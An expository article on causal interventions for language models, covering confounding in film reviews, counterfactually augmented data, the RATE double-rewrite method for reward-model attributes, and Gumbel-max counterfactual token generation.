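# Causal interventions on text: why methods built for images and tables must be adapted for language

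## Causal interventions, and why they are easier on images and tables than on text

In machine learning, a causal intervention changes one factor of a model's input or internal workings while leaving every other factor the same. Researchers use these interventions to find out what a model's answers depend on, and to build models whose answers depend on the right things. For example, a classifier trained to sort film reviews into positive and negative learns whatever correlates with the two labels, including things that have little to do with whether the reviewer liked the film. Researchers can expose this fault by changing only the suspect factor and checking whether the classifier's answer changes. Testing it on more reviews from the same source will not expose the fault, because the accidental correlation holds there too.

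Much of the theory behind causal interventions comes from medicine and the social sciences, where data are tabular, and many of the later machine-learning methods worked with images. In their survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) find that applying these techniques to language raises fundamental difficulties of its own. Understanding these difficulties requires some causal vocabulary.

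### A causal graph of a film review

*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of professional film critics, who use more jargon than other reviewers and tend to be stricter. Let N be the reviewer's style, X the text of the review and Y its label. A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effect. Here the arrows are N → X, because style shapes the wording; N → Y, because reviewers who use more jargon tend to give worse verdicts; and X → Y, because the content of the text affects the label.

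N is then a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither causes the other. Jargon and bad verdicts are correlated in the data through the path X ← N → Y, so a classifier that merely fits the data will treat jargon as evidence of a bad verdict. An attacker can then make it misclassify a favourable review just by adding technical terms.

A structural causal model turns the graph into equations. Each one computes a variable from its causes and a noise term ε, which stands for everything that the model leaves out:

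N = f₁(ε₁),  X = f₂(N, ε₂),  Y = f₃(X, N, ε₃)

Pearl, in *Causal inference in statistics*, defines an intervention as an edit to such equations. The operation do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged. This makes sense only if each equation describes a mechanism that keeps working when the others are changed, a property called autonomy. In *Causal Inference*, a comparison of three causal formalisms, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) warn that real systems do not always have this property. A treatment may change how a patient behaves or reports, and so disturb a mechanism that the intervention was meant to leave unchanged.

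Setting X differs from observing it, and two formulas show exactly where. For an observed text,

p(y | x) = Σₙ p(y | x, n) p(n | x)

and for a text that someone has set from outside,

p(y | do(x)) = Σₙ p(y | x, n) p(n)

(If n is continuous, the sum becomes an integral.) Both average p(y | x, n) over the styles and differ only in their weights. An observed text full of jargon is evidence that a professional wrote it, so the professional style gets most of the weight. When someone intervenes to set the text, its wording is no longer evidence about the writer, so each style is weighted by its share of the population.

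Suppose that professionals write 20% of reviews, but a certain jargon-laden text has a 90% chance of coming from a professional. The verdict for that text is negative with probability 0.7 if a professional wrote it and 0.4 otherwise. Under observation, the probability of a negative verdict is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.67, so the classifier answers "negative". Under intervention, the probability is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.46, so the answer changes to "positive".

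Statisticians call this calculation backdoor adjustment because the path X ← N → Y enters X through an arrow that points into it. Under Pearl's criterion, one may average over any set of variables that blocks every such path and contains no effect of X. The direct causes of X meet this criterion if all of them have been measured and the graph omits no common cause.

The result depends on the graph being correct. In the survey's example of clinical notes, Feder and colleagues draw the arrow from label to text instead, because a physician reaches a diagnosis before writing the note. A film critic's verdict arguably comes before the review too. If Y caused X, rewriting the review would not change the verdict, and p(y | do(x)) would equal p(y). Correlations among the three variables cannot determine the direction, so someone has to judge it from knowledge of how people produce the texts.

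An intervention concerns what happens in general when somebody sets a variable, while a counterfactual concerns a single case that has already happened. Wang and colleagues repeat an example in which a player stands to win $10,000 for calling a coin flip, says heads, and loses. The interventional effect of calling heads rather than tails is zero, since either call wins half the time. The counterfactual effect for this player is $10,000, because tails would have won. To calculate an interventional effect, we average over the noise terms in the equations, whereas for a counterfactual we keep their values from the actual case. A counterfactual review is what the same reviewer would have written after the same evening if the waiter had been friendly. Nobody observes it next to the real one, and most of the work in causal research on text goes into finding a substitute.

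### What the methods aim at

A causal robustness method tries to make a model's predictions follow the causes of the label and ignore spurious features, which predict the label in the training data without causing it. According to the survey by Feder and colleagues, spurious features become a problem when some factor Z leaves traces in the text and is informative about the label, but the dependence between Z and the label may not hold elsewhere. In their clinical example, Z is the hospital. Hospitals differ in how often they see a disease and in how their staff write, so a diagnostic classifier learns from formatting and boilerplate, and its accuracy drops at hospitals outside the training set. Benchmarks also contain spurious features. In datasets for natural language inference, where a model must decide whether one sentence contradicts another, the crowdworkers who wrote the examples used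 negation words in contradictions more often than people naturally do.

A feature is not spurious just because its correlation with the label changes between domains. The word "boring" is a stronger sign of a negative review for a book than for a kitchen appliance, but it bears directly on the reviewer's opinion in both cases, so a model should keep using it.

The causal view leads to two kinds of test. An invariance test changes something that should be irrelevant, such as the hospital's house style, and checks that the prediction stays the same. A sensitivity test changes as little as possible while reversing the true label, and checks that the prediction reverses too. A model that relies only on spurious features will fail the sensitivity test, because those features are the same in both versions. Both tests need someone to produce the changed input, and how hard that is depends on the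 kind of data.

### What the methods assume of their data

With images and tables, the changed input is often easy to produce. Four assumptions make it easy, and authors who work with such data seldom need to state them.

- *One can set a factor alone.* In a table of people who did or did not join a job-training programme, an analyst can overwrite the enrolment column and leave education and motivation untouched. Alimisis and Diou (2025), in *Learning Robust Intervention Representations with Delta Embeddings*, work with pairs of images, before and after an action, in which only the variables of the affected scene elements differ.
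- *Small changes are small in meaning too.* A slightly brighter pixel leaves a cat a cat, and someone a month older is in most respects the same person.
- *Noise and gradients are available.* One can add a random number to a pixel, which Gaussian smoothing exploits, and one can compute how fast a model's output changes as the pixel brightens.
- *Every combination of values can occur.* Statisticians call this positivity. Backdoor adjustment compares enrolled and unenrolled people of equal education, and if nobody with a doctorate ever enrols, that comparison has an empty half.

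The last assumption comes with a practical one, which *Chest X-ray Image Classification* (2023) states when applying backdoor adjustment to medical images: we can observe the confounders and divide them into strata. The adjustment formula then sums over the strata, weighting each by its frequency.

### One restaurant review

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), a dataset of restaurant reviews and human edits of them, uses a toy example: "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." The reviewer likes the food and ambiance, dislikes the service and does not mention the noise. An editor who sets one of these aspects at a time gets texts like the following.

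| Aspect set | Resulting review | Words |
|---|---|---|
| none (original) | Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter. | 7 |
| food: negative | Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter. | 7 |
| food: not mentioned | Excellent decor, but rude waiter. | 5 |
| ambiance: negative | Excellent lobster, but lousy decor and rude waiter. | 8 |
| service: positive | Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter. | 7 |
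| noise: negative | Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter, and noisy. | 9 |

If each word position is treated as a column in a table, the columns do not line up across texts. The fourth word is "decor" in the original but "rude" after the mention of food is removed, so "set column four" has no fixed meaning. Researchers often avoid this problem by working with only a narrow range of language. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes interventions that replace a single word in lists of exactly five items and in sentences with one fixed two-clause pattern. The paper explains that more variable inputs would have made the interventions harder to define.

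Changing only the review's opinion of the food takes more than replacing "Excellent" with "Terrible". The adjective describes both the lobster and the decor, so replacing it changes the opinion of both, and the "but" no longer makes sense: "Terrible lobster and decor, but rude waiter." The editor had to give each noun its own adjective. Improving the service also takes two changes, "rude" to "friendly" and "but" to "and". Deleting "Excellent" doesn't work either, because the review then reads "Lobster and decor, but rude waiter", and the "but" still suggests that the food was good.

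The opinion about the food is a concept, a property that a reader would name and that can span several words, some of which also serve other purposes. In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) give an example from political journalism. If a politician's name were removed from an article, a classifier trained to recognise the politician would probably still succeed. They describe a document with a structural causal model, in which a set of concepts and a noise term generate the text, and they flag its main assumption, that one can intervene on one concept while leaving all the others untouched. This is a strong assumption in their example, because the presence of Donald Trump in an article affects the adjectives, the other politicians mentioned and probably much else, and it is hard to say what the same article about someone else would be.

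The same concept in a text can also be changed in several ways. "Terrible lobster", "bland lobster" and "the lobster made us ill" all set the food to negative, and a model may respond differently to each. Causal inference normally requires a treatment to come in a single version, which is part of what statisticians call consistency. Wang and colleagues cite the effect of obesity on heart disease as the classic case where a treatment fails this requirement. Most concepts in a text also come in more than one version.

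Methods for changing pixels transfer to text even less well. A pixel's brightness can change from 128 to 127 or 129 without any viewer noticing. A model also stores each token (a word or piece of a word) as a number, but that number is only a label, so the token numbered one higher than "rude" could be anything. English has milder words, such as "curt" and "brusque", but no word a tenth of the way from "rude" to "friendly", and "rude" plus 0.3 is not a word. A gradient with respect to a word is therefore meaningless, because "rude" cannot increase slightly in any direction. Zhao and colleagues describe perturbations of language as "neither continuous nor l₂ bounded", where the l₂ norm is ordinary straight-line distance.

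The smallest edit to a text is to change, add or remove one token, but edits of this size can have very different effects. Replacing "waiter" with "server" changes nothing of interest. Adding "not" before "rude" turns a complaint into something close to praise, because it reverses the contribution of "rude" while leaving the word itself unchanged. Images have no equivalent, since no single pixel reverses the meaning of the pixels next to it.

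Finally, text can violate positivity in a way that more data cannot fix. Suppose an analyst wants to compare good service with bad while holding the wording of reviews fixed. Every review containing the words "rude waiter" describes bad service, so she will never find one with the same wording and good service. In their survey, Feder and colleagues describe the same problem in forum posts, where the question is whether a female or male icon on a post affects how readers treat its author. Some posts contain phrases that strongly suggest which icon the author chose, which makes it nearly impossible to imagine changing the icon while holding the text constant. The number of possible texts adds to the difficulty. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 2 × 10³¹ strings of length seven, so nearly every stratum defined by exact wording is empty, and most of the strings would be gibberish anyway.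 Tables can have empty cells too, but usually because nobody with that combination of characteristics happened to enrol.

### Discreteness and compositionality

Text is harder to intervene on only partly because words are discrete. A table column that records enrolment as 0 or 1 is also discrete, yet it is easy to set. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (2025) introduces a training method that uses the statistical independence an intervention creates, and reports better robustness than ordinary training for both discrete and continuous hidden variables.

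Making the person in a photograph look twenty years older is hard, even though pixels are continuous for all practical purposes, because no particular pixel determines age. Skin, hair and posture have to change together, consistently with one another and with the light, while the person's identity stays the same. Someone who edits a photograph pixel by pixel faces much the same problem as someone who edits a text by swapping words.

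The photograph is hard to intervene on, and the review harder, because of compositionality, which means that the meaning of the whole depends on how the parts combine. Images still have the advantage of a spatial layout. In *CausaLM*, Feder and colleagues discuss a technique by Goyal and others that replaces pixels in one image with pixels from an image of another class to see how they affect the classifier. They consider it hard to copy for text because it relies on spatial structure. A patch that shows a nose will usually still show a nose in the new image, but "excellent" no longer expresses praise when it follows "hardly".

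Discreteness and compositionality call for different remedies. Because words are discrete, text lacks in-between values, and therefore noise and gradients. Replacing words with vectors of numbers restores all three. The problems with the shared adjective, the telltale "but" and the reversing "not" come from compositionality. These problems remain with vectors because the model computes them from the same words, although a vector computed late in the model may already reflect the "not".

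Discrete text can also have continuous properties. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, observe that interventions on language models' representations have mostly targeted discrete features such as grammatical number, where a noun is either singular or plural. They instead studied verb bias, the degree to which a verb tends to occur with one sentence structure over another. They used activation vectors paired with bias values to find a direction that tracks the bias. Moving vectors along that direction towards chosen target values systematically shifted the model's preferences between structures. Nobody could make this edit to the words themselves, because replacing a verb with one of slightly different bias also changes the meaning.

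### Where one can intervene

A language model turns text into an answer in steps, and each step offers a place to interfere.

The model first receives the review as a sequence of tokens. In a text-level intervention, a person or program changes the words at this stage. A big advantage is that the result is also a text, so anyone can read it to check whether what it says about the food changed while what it says about the service stayed the same.

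Next the model looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of perhaps several hundred or a few thousand numbers. Embeddings deal with discreteness, because vectors can be added, compared by distance and perturbed with noise, and gradients can be computed with respect to them. But the vocabulary occupies only scattered points in this space, and the midpoint between the embeddings of "rude" and "friendly" is generally not the embedding of any token. Embeddings also don't address compositionality, because the lookup ignores context, so "excellent" gets the same vector whether or not "not" precedes it.

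The vectors then pass through hidden layers, each of which recomputes every vector using information from other positions. After a few layers, the vector at "rude" can reflect the waiter, the contrast with the lobster, and any negation nearby. Changing vectors at this stage, or after the last layer, is a representation-level intervention, which leaves the words unchanged.

The last place in the series is the encoder output, the representation of the whole text on which a classifier bases its decision. An encoder can also be a short first stage, with most of the network after it. Zhao and colleagues use a shallow encoder to map the text into a continuous space, where straight-line distance has a meaning. They add their random noise to the encoder's output and pass the result to a classifier that may itself be a deep network. In *CausaLM*, Feder and colleagues replace the encoder with one they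 have trained to be insensitive to a chosen concept. They use two graphs to explain how this differs from rewriting the text. When one intervenes on the text, the concepts produce a new text, which then produces a new representation. Intervening on the representation leaves the text unchanged, so they have to assume that the concepts generate the representation directly. They call this an approximation and accept it because a counterfactual representation is much easier to make than a counterfactual text.

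Interventions at a single hidden layer can be very simple arithmetic. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) works with a direction d in the hidden state h, along which the model's states differ according to the language in play. To push the model from one language towards another, the method adds a multiple of that direction:

h′ = h + α Δ d

Here Δ is the average displacement between the two languages, which the method estimates from calibration data, and α, between 0 and 30, sets the strength. To find out whether the model needs the direction at all, the method removes it:

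h′ = h − ((h − μ) · d) d

The dot product measures how far h lies from a reference point μ along d. The subtraction removes exactly that displacement and leaves every perpendicular component unchanged. Geometrically, this sets one factor and leaves the rest alone. It may still change more than one of the model's concepts, because a direction that tracks the language may also encode other properties that vary with it.

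A large enough push in any direction might disrupt the model, so as a control, the experiment repeats the steering with random directions scaled to the same length as the real push. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to d, so if the random pushes had the same effect, the effect would not be specific to the language axis. The control does not show whether any sentence could have put the model into the altered state. Abraham and colleagues caution that interventions on inputs or hidden representations can easily produce implausible inputs or representations unless the experimenter controls the interventions carefully.

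## Rewriting the text: human edits, machine rewrites and holding the rest fixed

An image generator can change one factor of a picture by building the picture from separate parts. Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, assume that an object's shape, its texture and its background each come from a mechanism of their own, and train one network for each. The shape network produces a mask m, which is 1 at every pixel of the object and 0 elsewhere. The other two produce a texture f and a background b. A fixed formula, which they call the composer, then joins the three:

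x = m ⊙ f + (1 − m) ⊙ b

Here ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Each network also receives a class label. *SKDCGN* (2022), a follow-up that distils these networks into another generator, explains that counterfactual images are made by drawing a label independently for each mechanism. One image might show a strawberry-textured teapot in a snowfield. Sauer and Geiger used the photograph collection ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so three independent draws agree only once in a million images, and neither texture nor background predicts the shape. The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) reports that Sauer and Geiger use the images to train a classifier that relies on shape alone. It also calls the method computationally demanding and hard to generalise.

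Separating the layers took some work even with images. The three networks start from BigGAN, an image generator trained to produce whole pictures, which could not produce a texture alone. Sauer and Geiger therefore cut patches out of the full picture and arrange them in a grid, and during training the object's texture gradually replaces the background in these patches.

The composer works because every pixel belongs either to the object or to the background. Suppose we try to write a mask for "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", with 1 for words about the food and 0 for the rest. "Lobster" gets a 1 and "waiter" a 0, but "Excellent" would need both values because it describes both the food and the decor, and "but" has no clear value. Filling the masked places with words from another review also fails. "We sent the soup back twice" expresses a low opinion of the food, but no part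 of it fits before "and decor". An image of a teapot with a strawberry's skin is still a usable picture, but combining reviews this way rarely produces readable text. A composer for language has to produce grammatical sentences and keep the argument coherent, and for a long time only people could do that.

### Edits by hand

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) asked crowdworkers to revise documents to fit a new label, while keeping them coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Adding these revisions to the training set gives counterfactually augmented data. They applied the method to natural language inference and to 2,440 IMDb film reviews, 1,707 of them for training. Workers revised each review to give the opposite verdict.

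They then trained classifiers on the originals, on the revisions, or on both. These are the accuracies of one of them, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions:

| Training data | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on revised reviews |
|---|---|---|
| originals | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| revisions | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| both | about 82% | about 92% |

Guessing would score 50% because the two labels are equally common, so the network trained on the originals did barely better than chance on the revisions. BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text, lost much less accuracy, falling from 87.4% to 82.2%. Training on the revisions alone causes the opposite failure because the workers left most of each review unchanged. If horror films tend to get bad reviews in the originals, the word "horror" tends to appear in good reviews after the revision. When the training set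 includes both versions, the word appears equally often with each label.

A simple classifier shows how this removes the correlation. Let x count the words in a review, let the classifier's score be w · x, and let training with the usual logistic loss start from w = 0. A positive version x⁺ and a negative version x⁻ of the same review together push the weights in the direction

½ (x⁺ − x⁻)

Any word that occurs equally often in both versions cancels. The pair teaches the classifier only about the words that the editor changed.

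High accuracy on the revised reviews doesn't prove that the augmented classifier is more robust, because its training data came from the same crowdworkers under the same instructions. A better test would use data from elsewhere and compare augmented training data with an equal amount of ordinary data, since the effort spent on edits could have gone into collecting new examples. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) ran this comparison for natural language inference, with original sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset, and stated the result in their title, *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. The models trained on augmented data did worse on some deliberately difficult examples.

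Joshi and He (2022), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, trace the disappointing results to the edits. The words that editors change are robust features, but editors do not change every robust feature. For example, an editor might reverse the invented review "The plot drags, and I checked my watch twice" by changing only "drags" to "races along". Checking one's watch is good evidence of boredom, but it now appears under both labels and cancels, as "horror" did. The edits therefore cancel any genuine feature that the editor leaves unchanged, along with the spurious ones.

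The second part of Joshi and He's explanation is that editors tend to make the same kinds of changes. The quickest way to make one sentence contradict another is often to add "not". If many workers do this, the edited data strengthen the correlation between negation and contradiction, one of the artefacts that needed removing. They conclude that a lack of variety in the edits limits what augmentation can do.

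These findings weaken the case for training on edited text more than the case for testing with it. A classifier whose accuracy drops from 79.3% to 55.7% after small edits to the reviews was relying on something other than the reviewers' verdicts, whether or not training on such edits would fix the problem.

### Rewrites by language models

Large language models have made edited text cheap. Earlier systems needed a model specially trained to produce counterfactuals. In *RATE* (2024; final version 2025), Reber, Richardson and colleagues instead give a general-purpose model an instruction in ordinary English, such as "Rewrite this response to express negative sentiment and change *nothing* else." They rewrote 25,000 IMDb reviews and then rewrote the rewrites for about $60, or roughly an eighth of a cent per new text. Newer benchmarks for explanations of classifiers, such as LIBERTy, also use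 language models in place of human editors like those who revised CEBaB's restaurant reviews.

Machine rewriting also lets experimenters intervene on properties that are hard to define by rule, such as helpfulness. The wording of the instruction then becomes part of the property's definition. Reber and colleagues point out that adding "providing additional relevant information or clarification" to a request for a more helpful response changes which attributes the rewrite alters. They recommend reading the rewrites and adjusting the instruction until they change the intended property.

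Language models are less reliable at writing counterfactuals that explain their own behaviour. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) asked models to change inputs in ways that would have altered the models' own answers. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, describes the models' performance as rather poor. A model can evidently write a fluent variant of a text without knowing how it would respond to that variant.

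More generally, a language model rewriting a text changes more than it was instructed to. A human editor leaves the rest of the text as it was, but a language model generates the whole text again, token by token, and has to reproduce even the sentences that should stay the same. It favours tokens that are probable given what came before, and correct spelling is more probable than a typo. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, nearly always corrected typos, whatever attribute they had asked it to change.

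### Rewriting twice

Researchers wanted to know what affects a reward model's scores. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's responses, and developers use these scores to train the language model to give better ones. If a reward model gives high scores to long responses, it may be rewarding the length itself or something else that long responses tend to have. Comparing the average scores of long and short responses can't show which.

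Let R(x, y) be the reward for response y to prompt x. Let W be 1 if the response has the attribute in question and 0 if it does not, and let Re(y, w) be a rewrite of y that sets the attribute to w. For a response that has the attribute, the obvious estimate of its effect compares the original with one rewrite:

R(x, y) − R(x, Re(y, 0))

This difference includes the effect of every typo that the rewrite corrected. RATE replaces the original with a second rewrite that restores the attribute:

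R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0))

For a response that lacks the attribute, the corresponding difference is R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)). Averaging the differences within each group gives the attribute's effect on the responses that had it and on those that lacked it. The overall effect is the mean of these two averages, weighted by group size. Reber and colleagues also keep the two averages separate, because making a helpful response unhelpful may have a larger or smaller effect than making an unhelpful one helpful.

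One of their film reviews, which starts with a vowel and is full of typos, received a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the spelling, and the reward rose to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the initial vowel, kept the correct spelling and again scored −5.6. By the single-rewrite estimate, starting with a vowel lowers this review's reward by 2.0 points, whereas the double-rewrite estimate of the effect is zero, which is surely right.

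The proof that the errors cancel in general needs two assumptions. Write a response as Y(W, Z, ξ), where Z stands for everything a rewrite leaves alone, such as the topic, and ξ for everything it may disturb, such as spelling. The first assumption is that a rewrite draws its new value of ξ from the same distribution whichever way it changes W. The second is that the reward is a sum of two parts, one depending on W and Z and the other on ξ:

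R = R₁(x, W, Z) + R₂(x, ξ)

If ξ′ is the value after the first rewrite and ξ″ the value after the second, then for a response with W = 1 the double-rewrite difference is

[R₁(x, 1, Z) − R₁(x, 0, Z)] + [R₂(x, ξ″) − R₂(x, ξ′)]

The first bracket is the effect of the attribute. The second averages to zero because ξ′ and ξ″ come from the same distribution. With a single rewrite, the second bracket would be R₂(x, ξ) − R₂(x, ξ′), where ξ describes the original text, and this difference need not average to zero.

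To test RATE where they knew the answer, Reber and colleagues put typos only into reviews that start with a vowel, and raised the share of misspelt words step by step. The first letter should not affect a reward model's score, so the true effect should stay near zero. The simple comparison of averages and the single rewrite both showed a growing penalty for starting with a vowel, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero. In a second test, they measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, using 9,374 reviews that they selected to make length and positive sentiment increasingly correlated. RATE's estimate again hardly moved. The single rewrite's estimate stayed close to zero but drifted downwards as the correlation grew, and the simple comparison's estimate changed with the correlation.

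The true effects are unknown for real reward models, but simple comparisons gave much larger estimates than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. This suggests that much of the "length bias" researchers had attributed to reward models came from the evaluation data. One model was a revision of another, intended to remove several biases, including a preference for long responses. By RATE's estimate, the revised model had improved less on length than it seemed, and it may have begun to penalise complexity.

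The reliability of these estimates depends on the first assumption, which is plausible for typos but less so for other side effects. Suppose that a model asked to make a review more positive also makes it more formal, while a model asked to make it more negative makes it more colloquial. In every pair that RATE compares, the more positive text is then also the more formal one, and averaging can't remove that difference. The second assumption fails if, for example, typos lower a reward model's score more for a helpful response than for an unhelpful one. Because RATE compares two texts with clean spelling, it would then measure the effect of helpfulness only for clean texts. Reber and colleagues present the assumptions as sufficient conditions, to show that imperfect rewrites can give a correct estimate.

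Rewriting a text twice also tests the rewriter. If the first rewrite changes only the attribute, the second should return the rewards to their original values. When GPT-4o rewrote a set of chatbot responses for sentiment and back again, the distribution of rewards shifted visibly. A newer model might pass this test, and anyone using one can find out by running a second rewrite.

### What it means to hold the rest fixed

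RATE estimates an average effect. It can't show what one particular text would have been if one factor had differed, because both texts in each pair contain incidental changes introduced by the rewriting. Answering that counterfactual question requires holding the noise at its actual value for that text.

Sometimes this takes only a subtraction. Suppose a diner's bill is Y = 20 + 15X + ε, where X is the number of courses and ε covers everything else. A diner who had two courses paid $58, so ε = 58 − 50 = 8. With three courses and the same ε, the bill would have been 65 + 8 = $73. The equation has additive continuous noise, so exactly one value of ε fits what happened.

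A language model instead computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler then draws one at random. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The sampler could draw a number U uniformly between 0 and 1 and return A whenever U is below 0.6. Someone who sees an A learns only that U was below 0.6, and cannot recover its exact value by subtraction.

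A second difficulty is worse because it remains even when all the probabilities are known exactly. In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019), who were studying medical treatment policies, give an example with four outcomes. An intervention changes their probabilities from 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. A sampler lays the outcomes end to end along the interval from 0 to 1 and returns the one whose segment contains U. Suppose outcome 2 occurred, so U lies between 0.25 and 0.5. After the intervention, the same U gives outcome 3 if the sampler lays out the outcomes in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, but outcome 4 if the order is 1, 2, 4, 3. Each outcome has the same probability under both samplers, before and after the intervention, so no data can reveal which sampler is the right one, even though they give different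 answers about what would have happened in this case.

The answer "outcome 3" is also odd, since the intervention made outcome 3 less likely and left the probability of outcome 2 as it was. To rule out such answers, Oberst and Sontag propose a condition called counterfactual stability. If outcome i occurred under probabilities p, then under new probabilities p′ the outcome can change to j only if

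p′ⱼ / pⱼ > p′ᵢ / pᵢ

Outcome j must have gained proportionally more than the outcome that actually occurred. In the example, this excludes outcome 3 and permits outcome 4.

### A worked example with two tokens

One sampler that satisfies the condition uses the Gumbel-max trick. It gives each token t its own random number gₜ and returns the token with the highest total:

token = the t that maximises log pₜ + gₜ

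The numbers come from the Gumbel distribution. Drawing u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computing −log(−log u) gives one sample. This distribution ensures that each token is chosen exactly as often as its probability requires. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) independently applied the idea to language models.

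In the earlier example, tokens A and B had probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. If the model produced A, and a change to the prompt raises A's probability to 0.7 and lowers B's to 0.3, stability guarantees that the token would still have been A, as Chatzi and colleagues note. A change that lowers A to 0.3 and raises B to 0.7 is more interesting.

To answer it, we have to draw noise only from the values that would have produced A. Ravfogel and colleagues first draw the winning total, which follows the standard Gumbel distribution when the probabilities are normalised. They then draw every other token's total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's log-probability and cut off at the winning total, so that no other token can win. Subtracting each token's log-probability from its total leaves the noise. They add this noise to the new log-probabilities and see which token has the highest total.

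Suppose the first step gives A a total of 0.40. Since log 0.6 = −0.51, its noise is 0.91, and under the new probabilities its total is log 0.3 + 0.91 = −0.29. What happens next depends on the draw for B. Here are two possible draws, both below the cut-off of 0.40:

| Old total for B | Noise for B | New total for B | New total for A | Counterfactual token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.50 | −0.58 | −0.94 | −0.29 | A |
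| −0.20 | 0.72 | 0.36 | −0.29 | B |

In the first row A had won by a wide margin and survives the change. In the second it had won narrowly and loses.

With two tokens, the choice depends only on the difference g_A − g_B. Under the old probabilities, token A is chosen if the difference exceeds log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, which happens 60% of the time. Under the new ones, A is chosen if the difference exceeds log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, which happens 30% of the time. Every difference above 0.85 is also above −0.41, so A is chosen again in 0.3/0.6 = 50% of the cases where it was chosen originally. Sampling afresh from the new probabilities would give A only 30% of the time; the extra 20 percentage points come from knowing that the model originally produced A. If the model had originally produced B, stability would guarantee B again, so the overall frequency of A is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which matches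 its new probability.

### What the method does to whole texts

Repeating this at every position gives a counterfactual text. Chatzi and colleagues run the model themselves, so they skip the inference. They save the state of the random number generator at each step and later use it to regenerate the same noise. In their example, a model writes that its favourite colour is blue and adds that this is the colour of the sea. If someone changes "blue" to "purple" and the model continues with fresh noise, it might thank the user for asking. With the original noise, it writes that purple is the colour of lavender, which keeps the form of the original reply.

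To measure the similarity, the researchers replaced one random token in each reply to 2,000 questions, once in the first half and once in the second, and had two 8-billion-parameter models continue from there. Continuations that reused the original noise were closer to the original wording than continuations with fresh noise. This was true even when sampling was limited to the most probable tokens, a common practice under which the stability guarantee no longer holds.

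The method can also reveal effects that don't show up in group averages. Chatzi and colleagues had one of the models generate fictional census records in which men and women had the same median income. When they changed each person's sex while keeping the noise the same, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose.

Ravfogel and colleagues instead keep the prompt and change the model. They used MEMIT, a technique that alters a model's weights to change a single fact, to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome. Ideally, a text from the altered model would differ from its original only in the city. In one example, however, the museum's date changed from 1308 to 1108 and its founder from a Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian. Across 75 sentences about the Louvre, 54.6% of the counterfactuals placed it in Rome and the rest still in Paris. They also started 500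 texts from the opening words of random Wikipedia sentences unrelated to the Louvre, and these counterfactuals differed from the originals by 10–15% in normalised edit distance, a measure of how many changes turn one string into the other. MEMIT was the most precise of the techniques they tried.

These distances are hard to interpret because the noise is tied to positions in the text, and a position, like column four in the restaurant reviews, has no fixed meaning. If the altered model inserts one extra token early on, the noise that originally went with the ninth token now goes with the token that used to be eighth, and the text after the insertion is close to a fresh sample. Ravfogel and colleagues observe that small differences in token choice accumulate quickly. A large distance may therefore come from one early difference rather than from a broad change in the model.

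### Whether the sampler's noise is worth keeping

Beckers objects to the Gumbel method as a whole because it treats a language model as a deterministic machine with hidden noise. The model's users and designers understand it as assigning probabilities to outputs and drawing from them. The method also assumes that replacing the model's sampler with a Gumbel sampler leaves the model the same. He argues that if the details of the sampler did matter, we should use those of the real sampler. Actual samplers use pseudo-random numbers, which might depend on the time of day, so the answer to "What would the model have said to a different prompt?" could change if one added "and on Wednesday instead of Tuesday".

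He proposes a much simpler rule. To find out what a model might have said to a different prompt x*, give it that prompt. In symbols, if the model answered y to the prompt x, then

P*(y* | y, x, x*) = P(y* | x*)

where P* is the probability of the counterfactual output y*. The original answer drops out because it carries no information about how a truly random draw would have gone under different circumstances. In the two-token example, A would have a probability of 30% whatever the model had said before. The rule works with any model that one can query, including commercial ones that do not expose their samplers.

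Two of his examples show how much the Gumbel method adds. In the first, a model picks a number from 1 to 1,000 uniformly, whatever the prompt, and gets 1. Under counterfactual stability, it would certainly have picked 1 for any other prompt, even though nothing connects the two draws. In the second, the answers 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the model gives 1, and a different prompt would change the probabilities to 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Stability allows both 0 and 2 but doesn't determine the split between them. The simple rule gives 0 a probability of 0.4 and 2 a probability of 0.6, while the Gumbel method gives 0.35 and 0.65. The only reason for the extra weight on 2 is the choice of Gumbel noise.

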